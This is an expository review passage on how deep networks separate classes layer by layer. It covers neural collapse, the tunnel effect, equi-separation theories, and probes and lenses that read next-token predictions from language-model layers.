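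Inside the tunnel of VGG-19, the spread within classes kept shrinking and the class means kept moving apart. In the fully connected and VGG networks, the number of directions with appreciable variation fell to roughly the number of classes. Probe accuracy can stay flat during these changes because it depends only on which side of a boundary each point lies.

A simple model shows how the two measures diverge. It has two classes of equal size, and each class's representations follow a normal distribution along the line through the class means. The boundary halfway between the means misclassifies a share Φ(−1/√D) of the inputs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

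| D | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 69.1% |
| 1 | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 97.7% |
| 0.0625 | 99.997% |

D falls by a factor of four from each row to the next, which takes about seven layers at ρ = 0.818. The first two of these seven-layer stretches add 15.0 and 13.6 points of accuracy, but the third adds only 2.3. After that, D could fall for another hundred layers with no visible effect on accuracy. So a network in which log D falls by the same amount at every layer can still have a tunnel, and should have one if it is deep enough.

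The length of the tunnel depends on how much spare capacity the network has. In fully connected networks of different depths trained on CIFAR-10, the tunnel always started at layer 4, so each additional layer only lengthened it. Doubling or quartering the width had a smaller effect. VGG networks needed eight layers to reach the threshold at a quarter of the usual width, and seven at the usual or double width. ResNet-34 showed no consistent trend.

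Harder tasks shorten the tunnel, and Masarczyk and colleagues found that the number of classes affects its length more than the number of images does. ResNet-34 reached the threshold at layer 9 when trained on three or five classes of CINIC-10, and at layer 17 when trained on all ten. VGG-19's tunnel started at the same layer on CINIC-10 as on CIFAR-10, although CINIC-10 is several times larger.

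The fixed starting point agrees with the stable effective depth that Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul observed. It fits less well with He and Su's results, in which deeper networks spread the same class separation over more layers. He and Su's networks were about a tenth as wide as those of Masarczyk and colleagues and were trained on far fewer images, which may explain the difference.

The tunnel forms very early in training. In a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the deeper layers' representations shrank to about as many directions as there are classes within the first 75 training steps and stayed that way. The tunnel's weights then changed much less than the extractor's. Even so, resetting the tunnel's weights to their initial values after training badly damaged the network. This is consistent with the experiment in which Rangamani and colleagues fixed the upper layers without loss, because the lower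 layers there trained with the fixed ones in place and could adapt to them.

A network can also work about as well without the tunnel. Masarczyk and colleagues trained versions of VGG-19 with fewer convolutional layers and got similar accuracy until the network had fewer layers than the original network's extractor.

### What the tunnel costs

Compression discards differences that the training labels do not require but another task may need. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted linear probes at each layer to tell apart ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, accuracy on the new classes was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and fell inside it. The fully connected networks have 1,024 units in every layer, so a drop in the number of features cannot explain their decline in accuracy. The decline was smallest on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes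 with CIFAR-10.

Another experiment measured the loss more directly. The researchers trained VGG-19 on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, after which it did poorly on the first five. They tried to recover the first task by fitting a new linear classifier with the original data. The classifier reached 74.4% accuracy when placed directly on the retrained extractor and 56.1% when placed after the tunnel. Swapping the tunnel from one stage of training for the tunnel from the other changed accuracy by about one point at most, so the tunnels' compression apparently depended little on which five classes the network had learned.

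Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested how general this cost is. They trained 64 networks from the VGG, ResNet and Vision Transformer families, 52 of them on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and the rest on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They then fitted 8,604 linear probes to the training classes and to other datasets, including flowers, birds, aircraft and pets. For each new dataset they computed

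r = 100 × (probe accuracy at the penultimate layer) / (highest probe accuracy at any layer)

Averaged over the new datasets, r was below 80% in 39 of the 64 networks, a result Harun and colleagues call a strong tunnel. It was between 80% and 90% in 13, between 90% and 95% in 8, and at least 95% in the remaining 4. These proportions are a poor estimate for networks in general, because the researchers chose the training conditions to cover a wide range.

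Random cropping and flipping of the training images raised the average r from 64.26% to 78.41%. Increasing the number of training classes raised r the most, and higher image resolution also helped. Having many parameters per training image, which Masarczyk and colleagues regard as the main cause of the tunnel, had only a small effect. Among widely used networks already trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Harun and colleagues found a tunnel only in ResNet-50.

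They also object to locating the tunnel by accuracy on the training classes. In a 17-layer VGG network trained on 32 × 32 pixel images, accuracy on new datasets began to fall at layer 9, but the probe for the training classes reached 95% of its final accuracy only at layer 14. Some layers therefore improved accuracy on the training classes while lowering it on new datasets. ResNet-50 may be similar. Alain and Bengio's probes for the ImageNet classes still improved markedly at its last block, so under the 95% rule, no tunnel would start before that block.

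Galanti, György and Hutter seem to disagree, since they argue that collapse makes representations useful for new classes. Their argument applies when a network is trained on many classes with many examples each, and the new classes resemble the old ones. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) reports that new classes form tighter clusters as the number of training classes grows. Fully collapsed representations of K classes vary in at most K − 1 directions, which is nine for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 999 for one trained on ImageNet. New classes therefore have much more room to differ in the ImageNet network.

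### Collapse on new inputs

Collapse extends to test data only in part. In an interview with AIhub (2022), researchers who study neural collapse said that they also observe it on test data, but at a much slower rate. Galanti, György and Hutter prove a bound that helps explain why. With high probability,

V(new inputs) ≤ (V(training inputs) + B)(1 + A)²

where A and B depend on how far averages over the training sample lie from the true averages. They shrink roughly with the square root of the number of training examples per class, provided the class means stay well apart. Even if V reaches zero on the training inputs, the bound for new inputs stays above zero with any finite sample.

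Test errors also prevent full collapse on new inputs. Suppose two classes have collapsed to two points, and a fraction e of each class's new inputs lands on the other class's point. Then V on new inputs is e(1 − e)/(1 − 2e)², or about 0.059 for an error rate of 5%. More compression cannot lower this value, because it only pulls the misclassified inputs closer to the wrong class's mean. Consistent with this, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) report in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not fully collapse on test data.

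The weaker trend across layers does appear on test data. Ben-Shaul and Dekel computed class means from the training images and found that disagreement with the nearest-mean rule falls with depth for test images too. Parker and colleagues measured only training data, so it is unclear whether the early drop in within-class variance they found also occurs on new images.

It is less clear whether more collapse is desirable. Ben-Shaul and Dekel added a penalty to the loss that pulls each representation towards its class mean, starting from a chosen intermediate layer. This raised test accuracy from 54.11% to 56.65% on STL-10, but only from 93.82% to 93.88% on Fashion-MNIST. For the language tasks, they used the test data to choose the penalty's strength and starting layer, which probably inflates the gains there. However, Hui and colleagues describe several settings in which more collapse on the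 training data went with worse performance on test data or new tasks. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul found that the nearest-mean rule applied to an intermediate layer tended to withstand corrupted labels better than the full network did.

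## Why training would spread separation over many layers

The training loss depends only on the network's output, and a wide enough network can fit its training data even if every layer except the last keeps its random starting weights. Shi and colleagues treat this as one extreme among many ways the same network can fit the data perfectly. Gradual separation must therefore come from gradient descent's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others, or from the penalty on large weights usually added to the loss.

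### Layers that start alike stay alike

In a network with two layers of one weight each, the output is w₂w₁x. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product w₂w₁, gradient descent with very small steps changes w₁ at the rate −g·w₂ and w₂ at the rate −g·w₁. The squares w₁² and w₂² therefore change at the same rate, −2g·w₁w₂, and their difference stays constant. If both weights start at 0.1 and the best product is 0.64, both end at 0.8. Every way of splitting the product gives the same loss, but the weights grow together because the gradient of each contains the other.

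Wang and colleagues, whose hybrid network kept compressing its classes through five linear layers, prove a result of this kind for deep linear networks. Such a network is a product of L weight matrices, W_L⋯W₁x, with no activation functions. They assume K classes with nₖ inputs each, at least as many dimensions as inputs, and inputs that are nearly perpendicular to each other and have lengths close to 1. They also assume three things about the trained weights:

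- the product of the matrices is the smallest one that fits the labels exactly;
- neighbouring layers are balanced, as in the example with two weights, with a small error δ allowed at the last layer;
- each hidden layer's matrix has singular values (the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions) that all lie at or just below a small number ε, except for the K largest and the K smallest.

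Balance gives all hidden layers the same singular values and aligns their directions, so a direction that one layer stretches is also one that the next layer stretches. If the inputs are exactly perpendicular and have length 1, the product of all the matrices stretches K directions by √nₖ. These directions contain the class means, and the deviations from the class means are perpendicular to them. Each layer contributes an equal share of the stretch, so it multiplies the class means by nₖ^(1/2L) and the deviations by about ε. Squaring both gives the factor by which the trace ratio Tr(SSw)/Tr(SSb) changes from one layer to the next:

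ε² / nₖ^(1/L)

The theorem proves this up to constants. For six layers, ten inputs per class and ε = 0.3, the factor is 0.061, so each layer reduces the trace ratio by about 94%.

The small number ε comes from the starting weights. If these are orthogonal matrices multiplied by a small scale ξ, gradient descent with very small steps changes each matrix in at most 2K directions and leaves the other singular values at ξ. Training strengthens the directions that predict the label, while directions that carry only within-class variation keep their initial scale, so each layer multiplies that variation by ξ.

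Linear layers can tighten classes, but they cannot make them linearly separable. When the inputs are nearly perpendicular and there are at least as many dimensions as inputs, the classes are separable from the start, and each layer tightens them only by rescaling directions. In a network with activation functions, the theory would apply to the layers after the classes have become separable.

### How far the linear theorem reaches

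Wang and colleagues can prove their assumptions about the weights only when the inputs are exactly perpendicular to each other and there are as many inputs as dimensions. In simulations with nearly perpendicular inputs, the trained weights nearly satisfied these assumptions in networks of various widths and depths.

The theorem also does not establish the law of equi-separation for He and Su's D. For exactly perpendicular inputs of equal length, all the within-class spread lies in directions that D leaves out, so D is already 0 at the input. One condition of the theorem, ε ≤ nₖ^(1/2L)/4, keeps the factor per layer at or below about 1/16, while He and Su's 20-layer network had a decay ratio of 0.818. The measures differ, but the theorem seems to describe much stronger compression than He and Su observed.

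Wang and colleagues also report that class means move apart at a linear rate. They take the largest cosine between any two class means and subtract it from 1. What they prove is that this quantity stays above

1 − 32(θ + 4δ)(2 − (l+1)/L)

minus a term that vanishes for large classes, where l is the layer and θ measures how far the inputs are from being perpendicular. This lower bound rises linearly with l, but the quantity itself need not. The bound is also positive only if θ + 4δ is below about 1/32. For three classes, inputs that meet this condition have class means with a cosine of at most about 0.01 before the first layer, so the means have almost no room left to move apart.

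The experiments support the result on compression better than the one on class means. In six-layer linear networks trained on 30 synthetic inputs in three classes, the trace ratio fell by a nearly equal factor at each layer and stayed within the predicted bounds. ReLU networks with 8 and 16 layers roughly followed this pattern. When Wang and colleagues started linear networks from a software library's default random weights instead of orthogonal ones, compression remained roughly geometric, but the separation between class means no longer grew linearly.

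The findings on depth also conflict. For a fixed ε, the predicted factor approaches ε² as layers are added, so deeper networks should always end with tighter classes. Wang and colleagues saw about the same decay rate at every depth in hybrid networks of up to nine layers. But He and Su's 20-layer ReLU networks ended with higher fuzziness than their 8-layer ones.

### Springs, friction and shaking

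The linear theorem leaves out activation functions and the randomness of ordinary training, and both affect how much each layer separates the classes. Shi and colleagues account for them with a mechanical analogy that began with a folding ruler. If someone holds one end and pulls the other slowly and steadily, the segments near the pulling hand unfold while the inner ones stick. Shaking the ruler while pulling makes all the segments unfold about equally.

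The spring-block model is a chain of blocks on a rough surface, joined by springs. Each spring's extension represents how much one layer lowers the logarithm of the trace ratio, so equal extensions correspond to the law of equi-separation. A pull on the far end of the chain represents the loss, friction represents the network's nonlinearity, and random forces represent the noise in training.

Without friction or noise, the blocks come to rest when neighbouring springs pull equally hard, which makes all extensions equal. With friction, a block stops once the spring ahead pulls harder than the spring behind by no more than the friction force μ. Each spring is then longer than the one before it by μ/k, where k is the stiffness. For example, if eight springs with a stiffness of 1 have a total extension of 1, each extends by 0.125 without friction. With μ = 0.02, the extensions rise steadily from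 0.055 at the first spring to 0.195 at the last. In the network, this corresponds to the layers near the output doing most of the separating.

Noise pushes blocks backwards as well as forwards, so the friction against backward movement begins to matter. Write μ₊ for forward friction and μ₋ for backward friction. Under strong noise, the difference between one spring and the next approaches

(μ₊ − μ₋) / 2k

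If μ₋ is 0.06 in the example, the difference is −0.02 and the order reverses, with 0.195 at the first spring and 0.055 at the last. At some intermediate level of noise, all extensions are equal. The model therefore has three regimes:

| Training conditions | Layers that separate most |
|---|---|
| Strong nonlinearity, little noise | Those near the output |
| Nonlinearity and noise in balance | All about equally |
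| Weak nonlinearity, strong noise | Those near the input |

The reversal requires backward friction to be greater than forward friction. Shi and colleagues argue that noise such as dropout accumulates from the input to the output, which makes the gradients noisiest in the deepest layers. This interpretation is plausible, but they do not derive it from a network's equations.

The three regimes match those that Shi and colleagues observed in trained networks. Small batches and high learning rates act alike in those networks because, to a standard approximation, the noise in ordinary training grows with the square root of the learning rate divided by the batch size. The chain also reproduced how separation developed during training. However, Shi and colleagues chose the friction and noise values to make the curves look similar, so the agreement is only qualitative. The model cannot predict how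 unequal the layers will be at a given learning rate.

Shi and colleagues model linear networks as having backward friction but no forward friction, so the layers should contribute equally to separation without noise, and the early layers should contribute more with it. A linear network trained on random perpendicular inputs without batch normalisation behaved this way, and a higher learning rate or 10% dropout shifted the separation towards the early layers. So if training is noisy enough, equal steps are not guaranteed even in the kind of network that Wang and colleagues analysed.

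In the spring model's formulas, the difference in extension between neighbouring springs is the same all along the chain, so extensions can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay equal. The model therefore does not explain the wavy curves on larger datasets, or the layers in a 20-layer network that partly undid earlier separation. Shi and colleagues also restrict the theory to networks whose inner layers are alike.

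### Representations as free variables

Most theoretical work on neural collapse leaves out the earlier layers altogether. The unconstrained features model treats the representations H of the training inputs at the last layer as free variables, on the assumption that a large network can produce whatever representations minimise the loss. In one version, it minimises

‖WH − Y‖² + λ_W‖W‖² + λ_H‖H‖²

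over H and the final weights W, where Y contains the labels and λ_W and λ_H set the strength of the penalties. The collapse of within-class spread follows quickly. For fixed W, the terms that involve one input's representation h form a strictly convex function, which has exactly one minimum. All inputs of a class have the same function, so they all end up at the same point.

Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2023), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, bring the preceding layer back into the model by adding the term β‖H − H₀‖² to the objective. H₀ contains that layer's representations, and β controls how strongly H must stay close to them. If β is large, a layer can move the points only slightly, and the best move is approximately a small gradient step on the original objective, with W kept optimal. They prove that the trace ratio strictly decreases along this path until it reaches zero.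 Adding a layer therefore tightens the classes relative to the distances between them, unless they have already collapsed. The result needs no assumption about the angles between inputs.

The result does not imply equal ratios, though. Within-class spread decays exponentially along the path when λ_H is positive, but β determines how far one layer moves along it, and the theory does not fix β. The result also applies most directly to a network that grows one layer at a time, with earlier layers frozen. Tirer and colleagues trained a fully connected network this way on CIFAR-10, adding up to ten hidden layers, and both D and the trace ratio fell as it grew. Other networks show a similar decrease when all layers train together, but the proof does not cover them.

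The analysis predicts that when classes are already nearly collapsed, the penalty on the representations matters more than the penalty on the final weights. Tirer and colleagues tested this in a ResNet18 by varying weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. Changing it in the convolutional layers affected collapse more than changing it in the last layer. Removing it from the convolutional layers left the classes further from collapse, so weight decay helps produce collapse in such networks.

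In *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model*, Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert (2023) add several ReLU layers after the free representations and penalise the weights of each. For two classes, they prove that in every global optimum the classes are fully collapsed at all of these layers, however many there are, unless the penalties are so strong that setting all the weights to zero is optimal. In the proof, the lowest achievable loss depends only on two singular values per layer. Both come from the same minimisation problem, which has a single solution, so they must be equal, which makes the two class means perpendicular.

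In this optimum, the within-class spread is zero from the first modelled layer onwards, so it does not shrink gradually with depth. The model can explain why collapse extends to several layers, but not why trained networks approach it layer by layer. Tirer and colleagues make the same criticism of such models, and for this reason they tie each representation to the one before.

### Fewer directions than classes

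With more classes, collapse at every layer may no longer be optimal. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) prove this in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* for at least ten classes when three layers follow the free representations, and for at least six classes when four or more layers do.

Weight decay favors spreading a stretch evenly over many layers because it penalizes the squared stretch in each layer. If L layers must together stretch one direction by a factor s, the total penalty is smallest when each layer stretches it by s^(1/L), and the squared stretches then add up to L·s^(2/L). With 20 layers, this sum is 20 for s = 1 and 31.7 for s = 100, while two directions with s = 1 give 40. Weight decay in a deep network therefore penalizes a few strong directions less than many weak ones. This preference is called low-rank bias, and *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank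 Bias* (2024) cites several studies that connect it to weight decay.

In a model without offsets, full collapse makes the class means perpendicular to each other, so ten classes need ten directions. Súkeník and colleagues construct an arrangement that needs only five and has a lower training loss. Each class activates a different pair of directions, and five directions form exactly ten pairs. The ReLU before the output turns the five directions back into ten independent ones, which the output layer needs to fit the labels closely.

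This arrangement conflicts with only part of neural collapse. The class means are no longer evenly spaced, since some pairs of classes share a direction and others do not. But the classes are still linearly separable. If an active direction has the value 1, a class's two directions add up to 2 for its own inputs and to at most 1 for all others, so a threshold of 1.5 separates it from the other nine classes. Within-class spread also still collapses. Súkeník and colleagues prove that this collapse remains optimal at the last layer for any number of classes and layers, and they found it at the end of all their experiments.

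Ordinary training can produce this low rank. Súkeník and colleagues attached five fully connected layers to a ResNet20 and trained the whole network with standard weight decay. The class means at the third of these layers spanned 8 or 9 directions on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 on MNIST, where gradient descent found the arrangement with pairs. However, the weight decay was 0.08 for CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for MNIST, much higher than the 0.0005 that Tirer and colleagues used as their baseline.

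With weaker weight decay, smaller learning rates or wider layers, training often ended in full collapse even though this has a higher loss than the low-rank solution. The solution that training reaches therefore depends on the path of gradient descent as well as on the global minimum. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extend the low-rank result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. They argue that full collapse appears often because it is more prevalent in the loss landscape than other critical configurations.

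### Why residual connections change the result

In a residual network, a block with zero weights passes on its input unchanged and adds nothing to a penalty on squared weights. Suppose each block multiplies a number by 1 + x, and 100 blocks must together multiply it by 2.718. Each weight x then only has to be about 0.01, and the squared weights add up to about 0.01. In a plain network of 100 layers, where each layer multiplies by its weight alone, the weights must be slightly above 1, and their squares add up to about 102. As a residual network gets deeper, the penalty for moving representations to any chosen positions can approach zero, so the representations can behave like free variables.

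Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, use this to prove that the global optima of such networks approach full collapse as depth increases. Apart from logarithmic factors, the distance from full collapse shrinks at least as fast as 1/√L in a network with L blocks. The proof requires layer normalisation, which centres and rescales each vector separately. It assumes almost nothing about the training data except that identical inputs have the same label. This condition excludes next-token prediction, where the same text can be followed by different tokens.

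The result is weaker for the standard design, in which the feed-forward part of a block has two linear layers. The weights of these layers multiply each other, so if both equal x, the block computes 1 + x², and x must be about 0.1 in the example. The squared weights add up to about 2, however many blocks there are. Súkeník and colleagues therefore have to assume that weight decay in all layers except the last gets weaker as the network gets deeper. They also give a dataset for which the classes do not approach full collapse if weight decay is constant.

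In experiments on two image datasets and one dataset of film reviews, last-layer collapse became more complete as the number of blocks increased from 2 to 34. These experiments compared the last layers of different networks, whereas a depth curve follows the layers of a single network.

The theorem also leaves open how much each layer contributes to separating the classes. The proof constructs a network that moves the training examples one at a time, with a separate group of blocks for each, unlike the gradual separation of whole classes. Súkeník and colleagues can extend collapse to any fixed number of final layers, but not to a fixed share of the network's depth. They expect that moving all examples at once would lower the loss further and make collapse progressive, but don't prove it. They also object to the straight-line model of Wang, Gai and Zhang because inputs from different classes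 can collide if they all move in straight lines.

### Compression along the directions that affect the output

Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, look for the operation inside a layer that compresses the classes. For each training input, they take the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's representation, which records how sensitive the output is to each direction. They multiply the gradient by its own transpose and average the resulting matrices over the training data. For a single output f,

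M = average of ∇f ∇fᵀ

and for several outputs the matrices add up. M is the average gradient outer product.

Suppose the gradient is (10, 1) for half of the inputs and (10, −1) for the other half. M is then diagonal with entries 100 and 1. Applying its square root to the data stretches the first coordinate by a factor of 10 and leaves the second unchanged. If the classes differ along the first coordinate and inputs within a class vary along the second, the trace ratio falls by a factor of 100.

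To isolate this effect, Beaglehole and colleagues use a network built without backpropagation, the Deep Recursive Feature Machine. At each layer, it scales every representation to length 1, fits a kernel predictor for the labels and computes M from that predictor. It then multiplies the representations by the square root of M and applies untrained random weights, followed by a nonlinear function. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the classes had almost fully collapsed after 18 layers. All of the improvement in within-class collapse came from multiplying by the square root of M, while the random weights and nonlinear function reduced the collapse.

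An observation called the neural feature ansatz connects this to ordinary networks. In many trained networks, a layer's weight matrix W has a product WᵀW that is nearly proportional to M at that layer. The weights therefore stretch the directions that affect the output and shrink the others, much as in the linear theorem. Beaglehole and colleagues found that in networks trained from small starting weights, most of the reduction in within-class spread came from the singular values and input directions of the weight matrices.

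This is consistent with each layer's activation function making new linear divisions possible while its weights compress the classes. However, the Deep Recursive Feature Machine fits a predictor of the labels at every layer, as greedy training does, so it builds in a reward for separating the classes in early layers, which the loss of an ordinary network lacks. In an ordinary network, M depends on all the later layers, and the ansatz describes a correlation without explaining how training produces it.

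### Which theories lead to equal steps

Only two of the theories can produce equal ratios, and only one of them proves this from the weights of a network:

| Theory | Prediction about depth | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks | Trace ratio falls by nearly equal factors | None |
| Spring-block chain | Equal factors only if friction and noise balance | Batch normalisation or fixed scaling in most of the networks tested |
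| Free representations tied to the previous layer | Trace ratio falls with each added layer, at no set rate | None |
| Several layers after free representations, two classes | Zero spread at every modelled layer | None |
| Deep residual networks and transformers | Last layer approaches collapse as total depth grows | Layer normalisation |
| Average gradient outer product | Classes tighten with depth, at no set rate | Vectors scaled to length 1 |

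In both theories that allow equal ratios, the steps are equal because the layers are interchangeable. The linear theorem assumes balanced layers, and the chain has identical springs and blocks. When the effect of friction or noise depends on a layer's position, the steps become unequal.

Batch normalisation probably doesn't cause the equal steps, since none of the theories requires it and linear networks came close to equal steps without it. The evidence is weaker for ReLU networks, because all those Wang and colleagues tested used batch normalisation.

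A proof of equal ratios for ReLU networks would have to handle activation functions in every layer. Wang and colleagues describe follow-up work that guarantees progressive collapse in networks with nonlinear layers, but only if the networks end in at least two linear layers.

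## How next-token prediction improves layer by layer

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text, so the next token corresponds to the class label in an image classifier. The equivalent of a classifier's depth curve shows how well a linear readout from each layer predicts the next token. Concepts such as sentiment or truth are not the training target, and their curves can have a different shape. He and Su (2024) found in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* that one measure of next-token error falls by a nearly constant factor per layer, which they call the law of equi-learning.

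### A regression on token numbers

A model's vocabulary is a numbered list of tokens, about 32,000 in Llama 2 and 128,000 in Llama 3. For each layer, He and Su fit one linear regression. The input is the representation h of the token at some position in a text, and the target is x, the vocabulary number of the token that follows:

x̂ = w·h + b

The prediction residual (PR) is the share of the variance in x that the regression leaves unexplained:

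PR = Σ(x − x̂)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ is the mean of x. A PR of 1 means that the regression does no better than always guessing the mean, and 0 means that it predicts every number exactly. The law states that

PR_l ≈ ρ^(l−1) × PR₁

for some decay ratio ρ below 1. The count starts at layer 1 because the embeddings contain no context.

He and Su tested 20 models with 117 million to 14 billion parameters. Most were transformers from the GPT, Llama, Mistral and phi families. The others were versions of RWKV and Mamba, which carry a running state through the text instead of using attention. The correlation between log PR and layer number ranged from −0.983 to −0.997.

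For these correlations, He and Su chose from eight text collections and generally reported the one that gave each model the straightest line. One version of Mistral 7B has a correlation of −0.991 on web pages from the C4 collection but only −0.850 on books. Many of the unselected correlations are near −0.96, which even a strongly bent curve can reach. The law also became noisier when they left out a normalisation step that they apply to most models' representations before the regression.

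They also score each regression on the tokens used to fit it. The 13-billion-parameter Llama models have 5,120 dimensions, and their main test used at most about 51,000 tokens. Even 5,120 random features would explain about 10% of the variance in a sample of that size. Since every layer has the same width, this should lower the whole curve without changing its slope.

### When the straight line appears

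In an untrained model, PR may rise with depth. In Pythia-1B, whose training checkpoints are public, the line was visible by about step 8,000 of 143,000, and ρ kept falling until training converged. In larger models, ρ was closer to 1, so each layer reduced PR by a smaller factor, but the whole network reduced it by a larger factor.

Whether the law holds depends on the training task. BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in hidden words, and T5 learns to reconstruct missing stretches of text. None of the three followed the law when He and Su used the next token as the target. With hidden words as the target, BERT and RoBERTa followed a noisy version of it, but T5 did not follow the law even on its own task. He and Su suggest that this may support next-token prediction as the better way to train, although they do not show that models that follow the law more closely perform better. A mismatch between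 target and training task cannot explain every failure, because BERT also failed to follow the classifier law after He and Su fine-tuned it on the classes they measured.

PR can rise or fall with depth depending on which token is predicted. When He and Su used the same representations to predict different tokens in four models, PR fell with depth for the next token and the one after it, but rose for the current token and the one before it. Better next-token prediction is therefore compatible with a loss of linear access to other properties of the text, including the concepts that become harder to read near the output.

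### Is the token number a sensible target?

If a text could continue with token 10 or token 30,000 with equal probability, the regression does best by predicting 15,005, which is probably the number of an unrelated word. Confusing two neighbouring numbers adds almost nothing to the error, even if one of the words would make no sense in the sentence. A model that gave the exact probability of every possible continuation would still have a PR above zero. The training loss also does not reward a linear relation between h and the token number. The output layer computes a score for each token that is linear in h, up to normalisation, but the expected token number is a nonlinear function of all these scores.

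Byte pair encoding, the usual way to build a vocabulary, repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new token, so common tokens tend to get low token numbers. A layer can therefore probably lower PR by making it easier to predict how common the next token will be, without identifying the token itself.

He and Su tested whether this order mattered by shuffling the vocabulary. PR still tended to fall with depth, but the straight line was much less clear. The same happened when they treated each token as a class and computed separation fuzziness. Prediction therefore still generally improves with depth when the measure changes, but the equal steps seem to depend on the original numbering. He and Su think the numbering may capture some structure of the language, but they leave the question open.

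### Does each layer contribute equally?

He and Su conclude from the straight line that every layer contributes equally, and that a model has reached half of its predictive capability by its middle layer. They report a ρ of about 0.993 for GPT-1, which has 12 layers, so the last layer's PR is about 93% of the first layer's (0.993¹¹ ≈ 0.926). PR cannot exceed 1 on the tokens used for the fit, so the 11 steps between layers together add at most 7.4 percentage points of explained variance.

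Over such a small range, a decline by a constant ratio looks almost the same as a decline by a constant amount. The first step lowers PR by 0.70% of its starting value and the last by 0.65%, so a straight line on a logarithmic scale is weak evidence that the decline is geometric. In the 20-layer classifier, fuzziness fell to about 2% of its starting value, and over that range the two kinds of decline would look very different.

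Whether the steps are equal also depends on whether the unavoidable part of PR is subtracted first. Some error is unavoidable because nobody can know exactly how a text will continue. Suppose PR starts at 0.90 in a 12-layer model with a ρ of 0.993, and the unavoidable part is 0.80. The first step then removes about 6% of the remaining avoidable error, and the last step removes about 15%.

A layer can also contribute in a way that PR does not measure. If a layer copies information from an earlier word into the current position, the regression may not improve until a later layer combines that information with something else. PR would attribute the whole gain to the later layer, although the gain also depended on the earlier one.

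### Reading predictions with the model's own output layer

Every language model already has a linear readout for the next token, the unembedding matrix W_U, which turns the last representation into one score per token. A researcher writing as nostalgebraist applied it to earlier layers in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a method known as the logit lens:

LogitLens(h) = W_U Norm(h)

where Norm is the model's final normalisation. In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the guesses gradually approached the final prediction, and the eventual choice was usually among the top candidates by the middle layers. Some predictions came much later. When a passage repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model had "plasma" as its top guess for the second occurrence only in the very last layers.

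The logit lens works only if earlier layers store information in the same coordinates that W_U uses. If W_U computes a token's score from the first coordinate and an early layer stores the same information in the second, the lens misses it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found such problems in several models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, they compared the average probability the lens gave each token with the average in the model's final output. At most layers, the KL divergence between the two distributions was 4 to 5 bits, where zero means they are identical. The final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

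The tuned lens corrects for the change of coordinates by fitting an affine map for each layer:

TunedLens_l(h) = LogitLens(A_l h + b_l)

Belrose and colleagues freeze the model and train A_l and b_l to reproduce its final distribution. Apart from the normalisation, the resulting predictor is a linear classifier on h, which makes it the closest counterpart to the probes that Alain and Bengio fitted to image classifiers. Its log loss tended to fall with each successive layer and was lower than that of the logit lens.

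In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B on text from Wikipedia. At the first layer, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about 33% at the output. Later layers changed around 80% of these early guesses. A common token is the guess most likely to be right when there is little context. The study also found that the model settled on punctuation and words such as "the" at earlier layers than nouns and verbs. If low token numbers mark common tokens, PR should change as the guesses shift from common to rarer words, which may partly explain why the numbering matters.

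### How much each layer changes the residual stream

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured what each layer adds to the residual stream instead of the predictions at each layer. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematics problems and divided the length of the vector each layer adds by the length of the residual stream it joins. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. Near the middle, the added vectors also went from pointing mostly against the existing residual stream to pointing mostly along it.

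Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on what later layers computed and almost none on the model's processing of later tokens, but it affected the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. They conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half refines the current prediction. Harder problems did not shift the computation to deeper layers.

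In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured the angle by which each layer rotates a token's representation. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers rotated it by nearly 90°. For 99.6% of tokens, the layers in between rotated it by similar, smaller angles of roughly 26°. The exceptions they checked were the first tokens of documents, which hardly changed in the middle layers.

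The angle and the ratio used by Csordás and colleagues are closely related. A perpendicular addition about half as long as the residual stream rotates it by 26°. A sharp drop in relative length should therefore also reduce the angle, especially if the later additions point along the stream and mainly lengthen it. The choice of measure probably doesn't explain why one model looks even and the other doesn't. The models differ greatly in size, and one was measured on mathematical texts and the other on ordinary web text.

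Studies agree more about what happens when models get deeper. Liu and colleagues found that the average angle in the middle layers is roughly proportional to 1/L, where L is the number of layers in the model. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from the layers of a small Qwen2.5 model to those of a larger one and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. These results, along with the higher ρ that He and Su found in larger models, suggest that deeper models spread similar work over more, smaller steps.

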